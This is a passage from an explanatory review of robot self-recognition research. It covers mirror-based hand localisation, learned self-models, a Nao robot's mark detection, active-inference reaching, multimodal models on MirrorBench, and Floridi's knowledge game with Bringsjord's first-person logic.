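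Reflecting the camera in the same way puts a virtual camera at (0, 0, 2), a metre behind the glass and facing the robot. The real hand is 1.62 metres from this virtual camera, the same distance as the reflected hand appears to be from the real camera. The robot can therefore treat the picture in the mirror as the view from a second camera, flipped left to right.

To use this view, the robot needs the mirror's position, which Nico calculated by observing its own hand. It had already learned how its arm and cameras relate in space by watching the arm move, so it could predict where its hand would be after a movement. It observed its hand in the mirror in several poses and calculated a viewpoint consistent with all of them. In the example, the line from the real hand to the reflected hand gives the direction n, and the midpoint of that line is on the glass. One pose would be enough with perfect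 measurements, but extra poses reduce the effect of errors.

| Mean error in locating the hand | Seen in the mirror | Seen directly |
|---|---|---|
| Position in space | 31.55 mm | 5.12 mm |
| Position in the camera image | 18.47 pixels | 5.66 pixels |

The spatial error was about six times larger in the mirror. Some increase is unavoidable, because the light travels further and any mistake about the mirror's position adds to the robot's other errors. In the example above, misjudging the mirror's tilt by one degree would move the calculated hand position by about 21 mm. With an error of three centimetres, a robot could still find a large object but could easily miss a small one. The geometry applies to any reflected object, but Hart and Scassellati measured accuracy only for Nico's hand, so their figures don't show how accurately the robot could locate other objects.

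Hart told Science Illustrated that the exciting part was that the robot used what it had learned about itself to reason about the mirror. This is a real advance on labelling, because Nico used its knowledge of its body for more than identifying itself. But a visual marker identified the hand, so Nico did not have to discover that the hand in the glass was its own. The designers also built in the assumption that the glass was a mirror, so they supplied what Mitchell calls mirror correspondence in the form of geometry.

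### The mark test that Nico was due to take

The press reported this work as one step short of self-awareness. BBC News reported in *Robot learns to recognise itself in mirror* that Nico "could soon pass a landmark test" and would take it in the coming months. Physics Today (2012) summarised the BBC's story under a headline about a student developing the first self-aware robot, and said Nico recognised its arm by appearance alone. Hart had told the BBC that he was working from appearance instead of motion, but that appearance included the marker on the hand.

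In the Science Illustrated article that wrongly said Nico had passed the mirror test, Hart distinguished his experiment from Gallup's and said it was about using a mirror "for spatial reasoning". Yale's account, reposted by Nanowerk as *Using robots to study self-awareness* (2012), described the method as a capability that a robot would need in order to pass the mirror test and added that no robot had yet passed.

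Gizmodo's *No, we didn't just create a self-aware robot* corrected several of the reports, although it understated the error as two centimetres. It also argued that people could safely remain sceptical until roboticists built counterparts to the brain functions behind human self-awareness. This much stronger requirement assumes that self-awareness needs something like a brain's organisation. The simpler correction, that Nico had located its arm but had not taken a mark test, does not depend on that assumption.

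Hart planned a full test. He told Yale Daily News that Nico would learn a three-dimensional model of its body and colouring, and that he would then change something about its appearance and have it find the difference in a reflective surface. He expected to do this within a few months, and the BBC said he would publish in the spring. No results appear to have been published, so it is unclear whether Nico passed, failed or ever took the test.

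Even if the robot had passed the mirror test, the result would have meant less to Hart than to some of the reporters. He described a self-aware robot as one programmed to know itself, and said such a robot doesn't think or feel. Ambarish Goswami of the Honda Research Institute called the planned ability "purely an image-processing program". The two men disagreed more about whether to call the ability self-awareness than about what the robot would be able to do.

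### Reaching by television

Five years earlier, in *Toward Video-Guided Robot Behaviors* (2007), Stoytchev had used a television to solve a similar problem. The paper adapted an experiment in which Japanese monkeys reached for food under an opaque panel while watching their hands on a screen. Neurons that fired when a monkey saw its hand directly also came to fire when it saw the hand on the screen, provided the video had no delay.

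Stoytchev's robot used its timing method to establish that the arm on the screen moved with its commands. It then had to relate the picture to the arm. From earlier random movements it had stored a body schema, made up of many joint configurations, each with the positions of its coloured markers in the camera image. It could keep track of an arm it could not see by estimating where its wrist should appear in a new posture, using an average of the stored positions that gave most weight to those from the most similar postures.

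For the reaching tests, Stoytchev blanked out the half of the camera image that showed the real arm. The robot moved at random and collected ten pairs of points, each consisting of the wrist's expected position, p, and its observed position on the screen, q. A standard procedure then found the rotation R, scale s and shift t that best fitted the pairs:

q = s R p + t

The robot applied the same transformation to its whole body schema, and could then steer the arm on the screen as if it were looking at the arm directly. When Stoytchev turned the second camera by 50°, the robot's average estimate of the rotation was within 0.2° of that. When he magnified the picture 1.6 times, it estimated the magnification as 1.606.

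Grasping was less reliable. When an object was visible only on the screen, the robot grasped it in all five attempts with a normal picture, four of five with the rotated picture and none of five with the magnified one. Stoytchev attributed the failures to poor colour tracking, since the robot had estimated the magnification correctly. He had programmed the sequence of grasping movements by hand.

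This robot matched each marker on the screen to one on its arm and used the match to act, which his timing classifier alone could not do. But it worked only in a flat plane, whereas Nico used a mirror in three dimensions. A mirror can also reverse a picture left to right, which no combination of rotation, scaling and shifting can undo.

### Robots that learn their own shape

More recent researchers have concentrated on the body model itself, or self-model, which is a program that predicts how the robot's body will move or what space it will fill. Hod Lipson's laboratory at Columbia University has worked on these models since 2006. Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* reports that the laboratory's robots could then form only stick-figure simulations of themselves. By 2022 the laboratory had a model accurate to about 1% of the robot's workspace. Lipson told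 Columbia Engineering that when the researchers displayed the robot's self-image, it looked like a "gently flickering cloud" that followed the robot's body.

That model needed five depth cameras. Hu, Lin and Lipson needed only one ordinary camera in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). Their robot, an arm with four joints, moved through its range of postures while the camera took pictures. They used 10,000 of these pictures, each paired with the joint angles, for training and validation.

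The network takes the joint angles and a point in space. It returns a density, σ, which indicates whether the arm fills that point, and a visibility, α, which indicates whether the camera can see the arm there. To predict the brightness of one pixel in the arm's silhouette, the software samples 64 points along the line of sight and adds up the results:

pixel = Σ σα

Training adjusts the network until the predicted silhouettes match the real ones. The model never receives a three-dimensional measurement of the arm, but it has to learn the arm's shape to predict how the silhouette changes as the joints turn.

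The robot can then use the model to plan its movements. A version of the model trained on the hand predicts which points in space the hand occupies, and the software averages these points to locate the hand. It then adjusts the joint angles until this average reaches the target. Using this method, the real arm traced a spiral and moved around obstacles whose positions the researchers had supplied. When they replaced one link of the arm with a bent one, the predicted pictures no longer matched the real ones. Further training on new pictures restored the model's accuracy.

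Hu and colleagues compare their robot to a person watching a reflection, but the mirror is an analogy. In the experiments, the camera stood a metre from the arm, and the software picked out the black and blue arm by its colour against a plain background. The robot therefore never had to work out which body was its own. Chen and colleagues' humanoid first had to choose its own outline from two. They also used its learned model to plan how the arm could reach a lamp through a hole in a board, and it succeeded in 10 of 14 set-ups.

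Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, used a camera mounted on a robot with 12 joints to learn a model of how its body moves, and tested the model on basic locomotion. In *Robot at the Mirror* (2023), a robot took random poses in front of a mirror and learned to associate each pose with its image. The researchers then replaced the mirror with a view of a similar robot, whose poses the first robot could recognise and imitate. This works because the method ignores whose body is in view, which also means the robot could not use it to identify its own body.

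Columbia calls the 2025 arm's ability "kinematic self-awareness". Lipson defines self-awareness more broadly as the ability to imagine oneself in the future. He told Quanta Magazine in 2019 that it starts with trivial questions such as "Where is my hand going to move?" By this definition, self-awareness comes in degrees, and an arm that can plan a spiral has a little of it. MIT's 2025 announcement of Neural Jacobian Fields, a system that learns to control a robot from video, also refers to "a kind of bodily self-awareness".

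Engineers can test this definition, but it leaves out first-person knowledge. Nothing in the Columbia network marks the arm as the robot's own. If the researchers had trained the network on joint angles and pictures of a different arm, it would have learned to predict that arm just as well. It counts as a self-model because of how the engineers connected it to the motors.

A self-model can also be less accurate than its pictures suggest. Hu and colleagues measured their model's accuracy by comparing predicted pictures with real ones, and acknowledged this as a limitation. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in their estimates of the joint axes. The models produced pictures of similar quality, but one misplaced the hand by 34.19 mm on average and the other by 2.49 mm. Changing the background from white to black reversed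 which model scored better on picture quality.

In a separate reaching test, both models predicted that the hand would come within about 0.03 mm of its target, but the actual errors were 7.6 mm and 2.3 mm. The Columbia arm's spiral is therefore better evidence of a useful body model than its picture scores, because the spiral required the real arm to move to the right places.

### Learning a face

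Lipson's group has applied the same approach to faces. In *Smile Like You Mean It*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) had a soft-skinned robot face make random movements and used recordings of them to learn which motor commands produce which expressions. The robot could then copy the expressions of people it had not seen before.

*Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extended this to speech. The robot again began with random movements, from which it learned a facial self-model linking motor commands to the appearance of its face. Software then generated a video of the robot's face speaking in time with a recording, and the self-model converted the video into motor commands. The researchers showed 1,300 people a synthetic target video and three robot performances, and 62.5% chose the new method as the closest match, compared with 33% expected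 by chance. The system worked in 11 languages, although Lipson said it had trouble with sounds such as "B" and "W".

According to Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026), the robot learned by watching its reflection in a mirror, but the paper itself describes a camera recording the face. The difference hardly matters for self-recognition, because in either set-up the software pairs motor commands with pictures of a face that the researchers have already selected as the robot's own.

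### A "self" inside the controller

Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, use "self" in another sense, to mean the part of a robot's control network that changes least from task to task. They argue that this part should encode the robot's body, because the robot itself is the only thing common to all its tasks. Their approach uses no mirror or separate self-model.

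Researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, turn on the spot and bob up and down, in repeated cycles. They then grouped artificial neurons that tended to be active together and measured how stable each group remained when the task changed. The largest group was on average 16.9 percentage points more stable than the rest on their measure. In robots that only walked, this difference was much smaller. Freezing the stable group while the robot learned a new behaviour preserved performance better than freezing an equally large group of other neurons, and damaging it did more harm. The pattern also appeared in a six-legged robot and a robotic arm.

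These interventions are good evidence that the stable group matters for control. They are weaker evidence that it represents the body, because gravity and the rest of the simulated physics also stayed the same, and a network could reuse what it had learned about them. Changing the robot's body while keeping the tasks and surroundings fixed would help separate these explanations. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues suggest future work on robots whose bodies change, and do not claim that their robots have self-reflective awareness or consciousness.

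## Noticing and reaching for a mark on the face

A robot can identify a marked face in the mirror as its own by matching the face's motion to its own movements, but this doesn't establish that the mark is new. To touch the mark, the robot also needs a memory of its unmarked face, a way to detect the difference, and a way to map a location in the mirror image to a location on its body.

Hoffmann and colleagues set out to give the humanoid robot Nao the ability to notice a mark on its face and reach for it. They began with psychology because they wanted a model of what a subject does between looking in the mirror and touching the mark.

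### Mitchell's two theories

Robert Mitchell's inductive theory is based on kinesthetic-visual matching and mirror correspondence. Imitation also depends on kinesthetic-visual matching, so psychologists look at whether good imitators are more likely to pass the mark test. Hoffmann and colleagues find the theory unclear on whether the subject matches postures or movements over time, although Mitchell seems to emphasise postures. The robot Nico matched movement, and Chen and colleagues' humanoid matched postures.

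Mitchell acknowledged that matching by appearance may be circular, because the subject needs a picture of itself to compare with the reflection but may have to recognise itself in a mirror to get one. He suggested that it could start with an incomplete picture of the parts it can see, a non-visual sense of its body, or a mixture of the two. The problem is worst for the face, because nobody sees their own face directly. A robot can avoid the problem by using movement to establish that the reflection is its own and then learning from the reflection what its face looks like.

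Mitchell's stricter, deductive theory requires understanding object permanence, the fact that objects persist, which includes representing one's own body as a continuous object in space. It also requires treating body parts as objects, which means recognising that one's hand resembles someone else's and that a hand would still be a body part if it were separated from the body.

The theory's inference from a reflected hand to a reflected body has a gap, because a small mirror can reflect a hand without reflecting the face. It is safer to infer that whatever is joined to the hand in the image is joined to the real hand. The argument also assumes the subject already knows that the mirror reflects its own hand. That knowledge is itself a form of self-recognition, though an easier one because the subject can see both the hand and its image.

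Both theories explain how a subject could recognise itself, but not how it notices a mark or finds it with its hand. Hoffmann and colleagues add that each of the abilities is hard to test, and that showing that they accompany success would still not reveal the mechanism.

### From the mirror to the hand

Hoffmann and colleagues instead propose a process model, which divides the test into stages. The subject must recognize itself in the mirror, detect the mark as something that does not belong on its face, and reach for it. The model keeps Mitchell's kinesthetic-visual matching and mirror correspondence as aids to particular stages. It leaves out object permanence and the treatment of body parts as objects, which would be very hard to program. They hope that a robot can manage without explicit versions of these abilities.

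The subject can recognize itself in the mirror by appearance, by timing or by both. If it uses timing, it does not need a picture of its whole body, and a picture of its face might be enough for the rest of the test.

A subject can also reach for the mark in several ways. In feedforward reaching, it works out where the mark is before moving its hand there. In feedback reaching, it watches its hand in the mirror and corrects the movement as it goes. It might also touch its face near the mark and feel its way to it. Hoffmann and colleagues doubt that animals use the geometry of the mirror to calculate the mark's position in space, as Nico did to locate its hand. They think a subject more likely registers the mark relative to landmarks such as the nose and mouth, then reaches for that part of its face much as it would reach for an itch.

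Hoffmann and colleagues propose an experiment with a distorting mirror, which could help distinguish these strategies. A subject that steers by the reflection could still bring the image of its hand to the image of the mark, because the mirror distorts both, while a subject that plans the whole movement from the mark's apparent position might miss. Hoffmann and colleagues also recommend recording where subjects look, how long they take and whether they touch the correct side of the face. Most studies record only whether the subject touched the mark, so they provide little evidence of how the subject found it.

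### Predicting a face and finding what is wrong with it

To simplify the model for the robot, they assumed that Nao could already identify itself, citing earlier systems that did so by movement, and focused on detecting the mark.

Nao first has to learn its face from its reflection. Hoffmann and colleagues compared two neural networks for this. An autoencoder compresses a picture of the face into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. A decoder receives only the head's sideways and up-down angles and produces the picture that the mirror should show. Training reduces the average squared difference between the real picture and the one the network produces.

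The decoder is closer to a self-model, because it predicts the robot's appearance from the state of its body. An autoencoder receives the marked picture as input, so in principle it could reproduce some of the mark and hide the difference the robot is looking for. The decoder avoids this problem because it never receives the current picture. In the tests, however, the two networks were about equally accurate.

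A simple subtraction, |I − Î|, gives the error at each pixel, but some parts of the face always produce large errors. Nao's eyes and the reflections on its plastic shell vary from picture to picture in ways that the network cannot predict. The software therefore calculates the usual error at each pixel, μ, and the variance of that error, σ², over many pictures of the unmarked face. The saliency of a pixel, meaning how much it stands out, is then

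saliency = (|I − Î| − μ) / σ²

The software keeps pixels above a set threshold, discards any group of fewer than 30, and treats the most salient remaining area as the mark.

In an invented example, brightness runs from 0 to 1. The usual error and the standard deviation (σ) are both 0.02 for the forehead, which is easy to predict, and both 0.20 for the eye, which is hard to predict.

| What the pixel shows | Error now | Error above usual | Divided by σ² | Divided by σ |
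|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on the forehead | 0.30 | 0.28 | 700 | 14 |
| Glint in the eye | 0.50 | 0.30 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Faint shadow on the forehead | 0.05 | 0.03 | 75 | 1.5 |
| Mark over the eye | 0.80 | 0.60 | 15 | 3 |

The glint has a larger error than the mark on the forehead. Subtracting the usual error still leaves the glint higher, at 0.30 compared with 0.28 for the mark. Once the software divides by the variance, the mark scores nearly a hundred times higher than the glint. In practice, when Hoffmann and colleagues set the variance to 1 everywhere, many parts of the face became salient and the software no longer isolated the mark properly.

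They call the score a Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual a value is. For a single pixel, that measure divides by the standard deviation, but the published formula divides by the variance. If the software followed the published formula, it discounted variable regions very heavily. In the example, a faint shadow on the forehead scores five times as high as an obvious mark over the eye. Dividing by the standard deviation would give the mark the higher score. The published formula therefore suits marks on smooth, predictable parts of the face, and the robot might overlook one on its eye.

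### Simulated faces and added marks

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the detector with 1,300 simulated mirror images converted to greyscale. The robot's head turned and tilted by no more than 5° in any direction. They trained the networks on 80% of the images. On each of the remaining 260, they digitally added a mark, such as a 14-by-14-pixel square, at a random place.

Both networks reached an average squared error of 0.01 on the test images. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the typical error was about 0.1 per pixel, which is large enough to explain why the software had to account for where errors usually occur.

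The researchers scored each detection by the fraction of the detected region that lay inside the real mark. Including clean parts of the face lowers the score, but missing part of the mark does not. For example, a detected patch of 30 pixels inside a 196-pixel mark would score a perfect 1. The measure is reasonable if the robot only needs somewhere to aim its hand.

More importantly, every test image contained a mark, so the scores do not measure how often the software would find a mark on a clean face. Gallup's evidence was that his chimpanzees touched the dyed spots far more often once the mirror returned than they had without it. An equivalent test for a robot would compare how often it reaches for its face with and without a mark.

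### Teaching the arm where to go

The physical experiments used a standard red Nao facing a mirror at a fixed distance. The decoder learned the robot's face from 800 real mirror images. A second, much smaller network then learned to reach. It took the position of the mark's centre in the image and produced angles for five joints: two in the neck, two in the left shoulder and one in the left elbow.

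To train this network, Hoffmann and colleagues manually moved the robot's head and arm until its hand was close to a mark, then recorded the joint angles and the mark's position in the image. With examples from different places on the face, the network could estimate suitable angles for places in between. The examples covered only the face, and the researchers warn that a mark elsewhere could produce an unwanted movement.

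Nao's reaching is feedforward and uses no explicit knowledge of mirrors. Its network maps a position in an image directly to a posture, whereas Nico calculated where the mirror was and used that to find points in space. If someone moved or tilted the mirror, the same spot on the face could appear elsewhere in the image, and Nao's network has no information about the mirror to correct for this.

The researchers stuck notes of different colours and sizes on the robot's face, moving the note after each reach. They repeated this in front of a different mirror with a second Nao that looked very different, with custom covers and pressure-sensitive skin over its face. They had to retrain the networks for the second robot. The paper shows three example trials for each robot, but gives no success rate or total number of attempts for either. It shows that the method can work on two physical robots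 with different faces, but not how reliably.

| Step | How Nao came to do it |
|---|---|
| Recognising the reflection as itself | Assumed |
| Finding the head in the picture | Compared the picture with an example image of a robot head that the researchers supplied |
| Knowing its normal appearance | Learned from its reflection |
| Knowing which parts of its face vary | Calculated from its prediction errors |
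| Deciding that the most salient area is the mark | Programmed |
| Having a reason to touch it | Programmed: detecting a mark triggers the reach |
| Finding the mark with its hand | Learned from postures that the researchers set by hand |

The experiments did not test the robot with another robot in place of the mirror. If it had faced a second red Nao that looked straight ahead with a note on its forehead, it would probably have found the note and reached for its own forehead, because the software assumes that the face in view is the robot's own and never checks. Such a touch would not count by the standard that Hoffmann and colleagues apply to animals.

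They also object to training animals to touch marks for a reward, because an animal could learn the response without recognising itself or noticing anything new. Their robot did have to notice something new, but it was taught its response and skipped the recognition stage. They acknowledge this, describing the reaching as engineered and saying that the robot passes by "side-stepping" some of the test's components.

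An observer can also find a mark without detecting a change, because a bright spot on a face attracts attention whether or not the observer remembers the face without it. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the mark test may therefore measure only the ability to reach for a conspicuous target on one's face using a mirror. They suggest comparing people's responses to a mark on their own face and to one on a different face shown in the mirror. Nao's software does use a remembered appearance, so it would also detect a missing feature, such as a patch of colour, but the experiments tested only added marks.

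### Learning the mapping through touch

Nobody sets an infant's or animal's arms in the right posture, so they need another way to match a spot in the mirror to a place on the body. Touch could provide it, because a person who touches their nose in front of a mirror feels and sees the contact at the same time.

There is some evidence for this in monkeys. Hoffmann and colleagues cite experiments in which Chang and others trained macaques with a high-power laser, so that the monkeys could associate a spot in the mirror with a sensation on their skin. The monkeys later did better in the mirror test. *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch*, from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a study in which babies whom researchers prompted to touch their own faces recognised themselves earlier than babies who were not prompted. This suggests that touching the face helps,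 but it does not by itself show that the babies were learning where things in the mirror are on their bodies.

An earlier model by Fuke and colleagues took a related approach to the parts of the body that a robot can't see. It learned how joint movements change the hand's position in the camera image. When the hand passed out of view, the model added up these changes to estimate where the hand would appear. As the robot touched its face, the model linked each estimated position to the touch sensor that responded. A robot could in principle combine such a map of its face with Nao's mark detector, and its builders would then have to teach it less.

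### Reaching for a sticker without being taught

Nao reached because its program sent its hand to any mark it detected. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that people instead reach because the mark creates a visual error, which the body acts to reduce. They cite an experiment in which people made involuntary movements that reduced a conflict between their senses.

A simulated agent from Yasuo Kuniyoshi's group at the University of Tokyo reaches for a mark without using a mirror. In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) gave the agent a "self-prior", a learned estimate of how probable each combination of sensations is, based on what it has sensed before. The agent plans actions to bring its sensations back to what is familiar. Its preferred sensations come from its experience, whereas in most active inference models the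 designer fixes them.

In the simpler of two simulations, the agent's right hand can be in any of five positions, three of them above its left arm. Each of those three has a touch sensor, which responds to the hand or to a sticker. The agent senses the position of its hand and the state of the sensors, which gives 40 possible combinations. When the agent can predict exactly what it will sense, the cost of a future step is

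cost = −ln P(o)

where P(o) is the self-prior's probability for the expected sensation, o.

After 10,000 random movements without a sticker, the agent has learned that it feels a touch only where its hand is. Suppose its hand is off the arm and someone puts a sticker at position 1. The agent has almost never felt a touch there with its hand elsewhere, so the probability might be 0.0001. That gives a surprisal (the negative natural log of the probability) of 9.2, which the agent tries to minimize. If the hand moves to position 1, the agent feels a single touch in the same place as its hand, which is common, with a probability of about 0.2 and a surprisal of 1.6. The agent plans four steps ahead and the sticker is three steps away, so going straight to it gives a much lower total surprisal than staying put. When Kim and colleagues ran the simulation, the hand went to the sticker, and followed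 it when they moved it to position 3.

The agent's hand moves to the sticker because a covered sticker feels like an ordinary touch of the hand, not because the agent has a goal of touching or removing it. The agent needs to sense position as well as touch because touch alone would not distinguish a sticker from its own hand.

Kim and colleagues then left the sticker at position 3 for another 20,000 random movements. The agent stopped reaching for it consistently, but still reached for a sticker at position 1. The old sticker had become part of what the agent normally felt. Nao's memory of its face stayed fixed after training, so by the same formula it would keep detecting a note indefinitely.

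The second simulation is more realistic. The agent can move its right hand continuously in three dimensions, over a left forearm covered by a grid of 80 by 30 touch sensors. Neural networks learn how the agent's sensations change as it moves, how probable those sensations are and which actions make them more familiar. After 2,000 episodes, the agent reached for a sticker, kept touching it and eventually removed it. Kim and colleagues ran 64 tests, trying each of eight trained agents in eight versions of the environment. They chose the agent in their illustration for its clarity, so the reach it shows is probably better than a typical one.

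The researchers did not reward the agent for reaching or show it how to reach, but they still shaped what it learned. They included a sticker in half of the training episodes, which gave the agent plenty of practice. For the self-prior, they chose a separate mixture with a sticker in only about 5% of episodes, so the agent learned to treat a bare arm as normal. They also made the sticker disappear when the hand stayed over it for ten steps in a row.

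This agent would need much more than a camera to pass a mark test. It feels the sticker, whereas Gallup chose a dye his chimpanzees could not feel. Kim and colleagues expect that a version with vision would also reach for rarely seen objects outside its body. In front of a mirror, it might well reach for the unfamiliar spot in the glass. It would still have to learn that the spot is on its own face, the step Hoffmann and colleagues taught by hand.

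### General-purpose models with a mirror

In *MirrorBench*, simulated agents face a mirror, and the models controlling them had no special training for the task. Guo and colleagues tested 18 models that take in images and text. At each step, the model received a picture from a fixed camera and chose one of six directions to move the hand. It was allowed ten more steps than the shortest route required. People under the same conditions always reached the mark. The most successful model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached it in 17% of trials, compared with 1.5% for random movement.

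Success dropped sharply between levels, which the average doesn't show. When the instructions mentioned the mirror and explained how to reason about it, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded half the time. Without the explanation, the best model, GPT-4.1, succeeded 27% of the time. When the instructions didn't mention the mirror, none of the 18 models reached the mark in any trial. Success remained close to zero at the hardest level, where the models also had to work out that the mark was on their own body.

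Some models did worse than random movement because they steered the hand towards the reflected body instead of the real one. This is a failure of mirror correspondence, a more basic problem than failing to recognise oneself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 22% of trials with a human-looking body but only 4% with a robotic one, and most models made less progress with robotic bodies. Guo and colleagues attribute this to training data that contains far more pictures of people than of robots. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what the newest ones can do.

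## The knowledge game and first-person knowledge in Nao robots

In a knowledge game, each player must deduce a fact about itself from limited evidence, as at the hardest level of *MirrorBench*, but without a mirror. In 2015, researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State programmed three Nao robots to play one, and several news outlets reported that a robot had become self-aware. The research leader did not believe this, and the game's inventor had designed it to answer a question about people.

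### A test for not being a zombie

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. The philosopher Fred Dretske asked how people know that they are not zombies. He did not doubt that they know it, but he could not find their evidence. When someone sees beer in the fridge, what they see is evidence about the fridge but not evidence that they are having an experience.

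In *Consciousness, Agents and the Knowledge Game* (2005), the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a test that players could pass and then cite to explain how they know they are conscious. It would work like a cookery test. People who cook well may not be able to point to any feeling as evidence of their skill, but they can pass the test and explain that this is how they know. Passing Floridi's test would show that a player is conscious, but failing would show nothing. He noted that infants, chimpanzees and dolphins pass mirror tests but could not take this one, because it depends on language and logic.

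He designed the test to separate people, zombies and the robots of the time. His zombies perceive, reason and use language as well as people do, but they lack phenomenal consciousness and self-consciousness (by which he means awareness of one's own identity, thoughts and experiences). The rules forbid players to find the answer by introspection or running a check on themselves, so they have to infer it from information the game provides.

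### Four versions of the game

In the classic version, a guard shows three prisoners five fezzes, three red and two blue. He blindfolds the prisoners, puts a red fez on each of them and hides the two blue ones. When he removes the blindfolds, each prisoner can see the others' fezzes but not his own. The guard asks each in turn what colour he is wearing.

Prisoner A answers that he doesn't know whether his fez is red or blue. If B and C were both wearing blue, A would know that his own fez was red, because there are only two blue ones. From his answer, the others learn that at least one of B and C is wearing red. B then answers that he doesn't know either. If C's fez were blue, B would know that his own was red, so C can work out from the two answers that his own fez is red, without seeing the others' fezzes.

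Any system that reasons correctly can win this version. Floridi points out that three networked computers could use the same reasoning to work out that they were switched on. He therefore looked for sources of information that only some players could use.

| Version | What each prisoner receives | What gives the answer away | Who can win, according to Floridi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fezzes | A red fez (three red, two blue) | The other players' answers | People, zombies and robots |
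| Boots | Boots that crush the feet (three crushing pairs, two ordinary) | The boots themselves | People, zombies and robots with a suitable sensor |
| Drinks | Water (three glasses of water, two of a drink that deafens) | The question | People and zombies |
| Tablets | A harmless tablet (three harmless, two that make the taker dumb) | The player's own answer | People |

The boots version does not distinguish robots from people, because a robot with a pressure sensor would detect the boots as quickly as a person would. In the drinks version, a prisoner can infer that he is not deaf from hearing the guard's question, though not from its wording. Floridi argued that existing and foreseeable robots would lose, because they could not reason backwards from a question to the conditions for receiving it. A programmer could supply the answer to this question in advance, but Floridi dismissed that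 as a trick that wins one instance of the game without giving the robot the general ability.

### Speaking as evidence

In the tablet version, the guard asks A which tablet he has taken. A can't tell, so he says that he doesn't know. Having heard himself, he can reason as follows:

1. If I had taken a dumbing tablet, I could not have spoken.
2. I have just spoken.
3. Therefore I did not take a dumbing tablet.

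He then corrects his answer. Floridi adds that the game does not depend on speech, since the tablets could paralyse the arms instead and the players could answer by raising a hand.

The second step is the most philosophically interesting. A player who registers only that somebody spoke learns nothing about his own tablet. Floridi argues that A has to recognise that the agent who spoke, the agent who didn't know and the agent who took the tablet are the same agent, and that he is that agent. On Floridi's account, a zombie can have true information about the agent called A without knowing that it is A, so it would not correct its answer.

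The last prisoner to answer can get round this by counting voices. All three have taken harmless tablets, so once he has answered he has heard three voices and can conclude that nobody took a dumbing tablet, even if he doesn't know which voice was his. Floridi accepts that a team of zombies could win this way, but replies that the test should apply only to A, who answers first and has no other voices to count.

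Floridi also has to show that self-consciousness implies phenomenal consciousness, because Dretske's question was about experience. He argues that nobody can be aware of being in a state without there being something it is like for them to be in it. He cites the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who had argued that some forms of phenomenal consciousness imply some forms of self-consciousness. Floridi needs the reverse, which Kriegel's conclusion does not establish, but he calls it the easier half to defend and notes that Dretske accepts a connection between the two kinds of consciousness.

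A more basic difficulty is that Floridi's zombies lose because he defines them as unable to identify themselves. In many philosophical arguments, a zombie is an exact functional copy of a person, so it would correct its answer just as a person would. Winning therefore shows that a player can identify itself, but whether that requires experience remains an open question.

### The shopper with the torn sack

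In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry explained what is special about identifying oneself. He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with a torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

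Perry argues that no other description of him can replace "I" in this explanation. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". A longer description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in the store", has the same problem. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where or when. Perry calls indexicals essential when they can't be replaced in explanations like this one. "Now" is another example, because a professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon may sit in his office until he realises that it starts *now*.

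In a version described by Torres and colleagues, Perry looks in a mirror and sees a man with a leaking bag of sugar. He believes that the man is making a mess but doesn't realise that the man is himself, so he lacks first-person, or *de se*, knowledge.

Some philosophers deny that indexicals are essential. Ruth Millikan, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), argues that guiding an action doesn't generally require taking account of the relation between an indexical and what it refers to. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went further in a 2013 book, which, according to *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, set out to show that the entire topic is an illusion. Perry maintained in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that there are some, at least in the sense he had intended.

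The dispute affects what a builder has to give the robot. If Perry is right, a robot that stores facts about "robot 3" also needs something that works like "I". If Millikan is right, an ordinary internal name might be enough, as long as the program connects it to the robot's own sensors and motors.

### A symbol for "I" and a simulated mark test

Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer follows Perry. Its robots reason in a formal language called the Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus, or DCEC\*, which has operators for what an agent knows, believes, perceives, wants and intends. The symbol I\* marks a first-person proposition. For example,

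B(I, now, holds(red-splotched(I\*), now))

means "I believe now that I myself have a red splotch".

In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (2015), Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues explain that I\* does not behave like an ordinary name. If an agent has a first-person belief that it has some attribute, one can't prove in the logic from this belief that any named individual has that attribute. This is consistent with Perry's point that "I" and a name are not interchangeable, although his supermarket case concerns the opposite step, from a belief about a named person to a belief about oneself.

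The group had already used this notation in Cogito, a robot that passes a mark test in simulation. Cogito's program contains these premises:

- **Imitation:** if another agent performs the same action as me at the same moment, and does so twice, I know that it is my reflection.
- **Waving:** I wave left and then right, and I perceive myself doing so.
- **Mirror physics:** if I see a red splotch on an agent that I believe is my reflection, I believe that I have one too.
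- **Wiping:** I know that wiping my forehead removes the splotch.
- **Planning:** if I intend that something should stop being the case, and know of an action that would end it, I intend to perform that action.
- **No splotch:** I do not want the splotch.

The software can then prove each step. The figure in the mirror waves left and right when Cogito does, so it is Cogito's reflection. The reflection has a splotch, so Cogito has one. Cogito's goal is to have no splotch, and wiping removes it, so Cogito wipes its forehead.

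Cogito's program explicitly infers "I have a splotch" from "the figure in the mirror has a splotch". The shopper in front of the mirror had failed to make this inference, and most of the robots in front of real mirrors did not make it either. Nico's software, for example, labeled a moving patch "self" but inferred nothing further about Nico.

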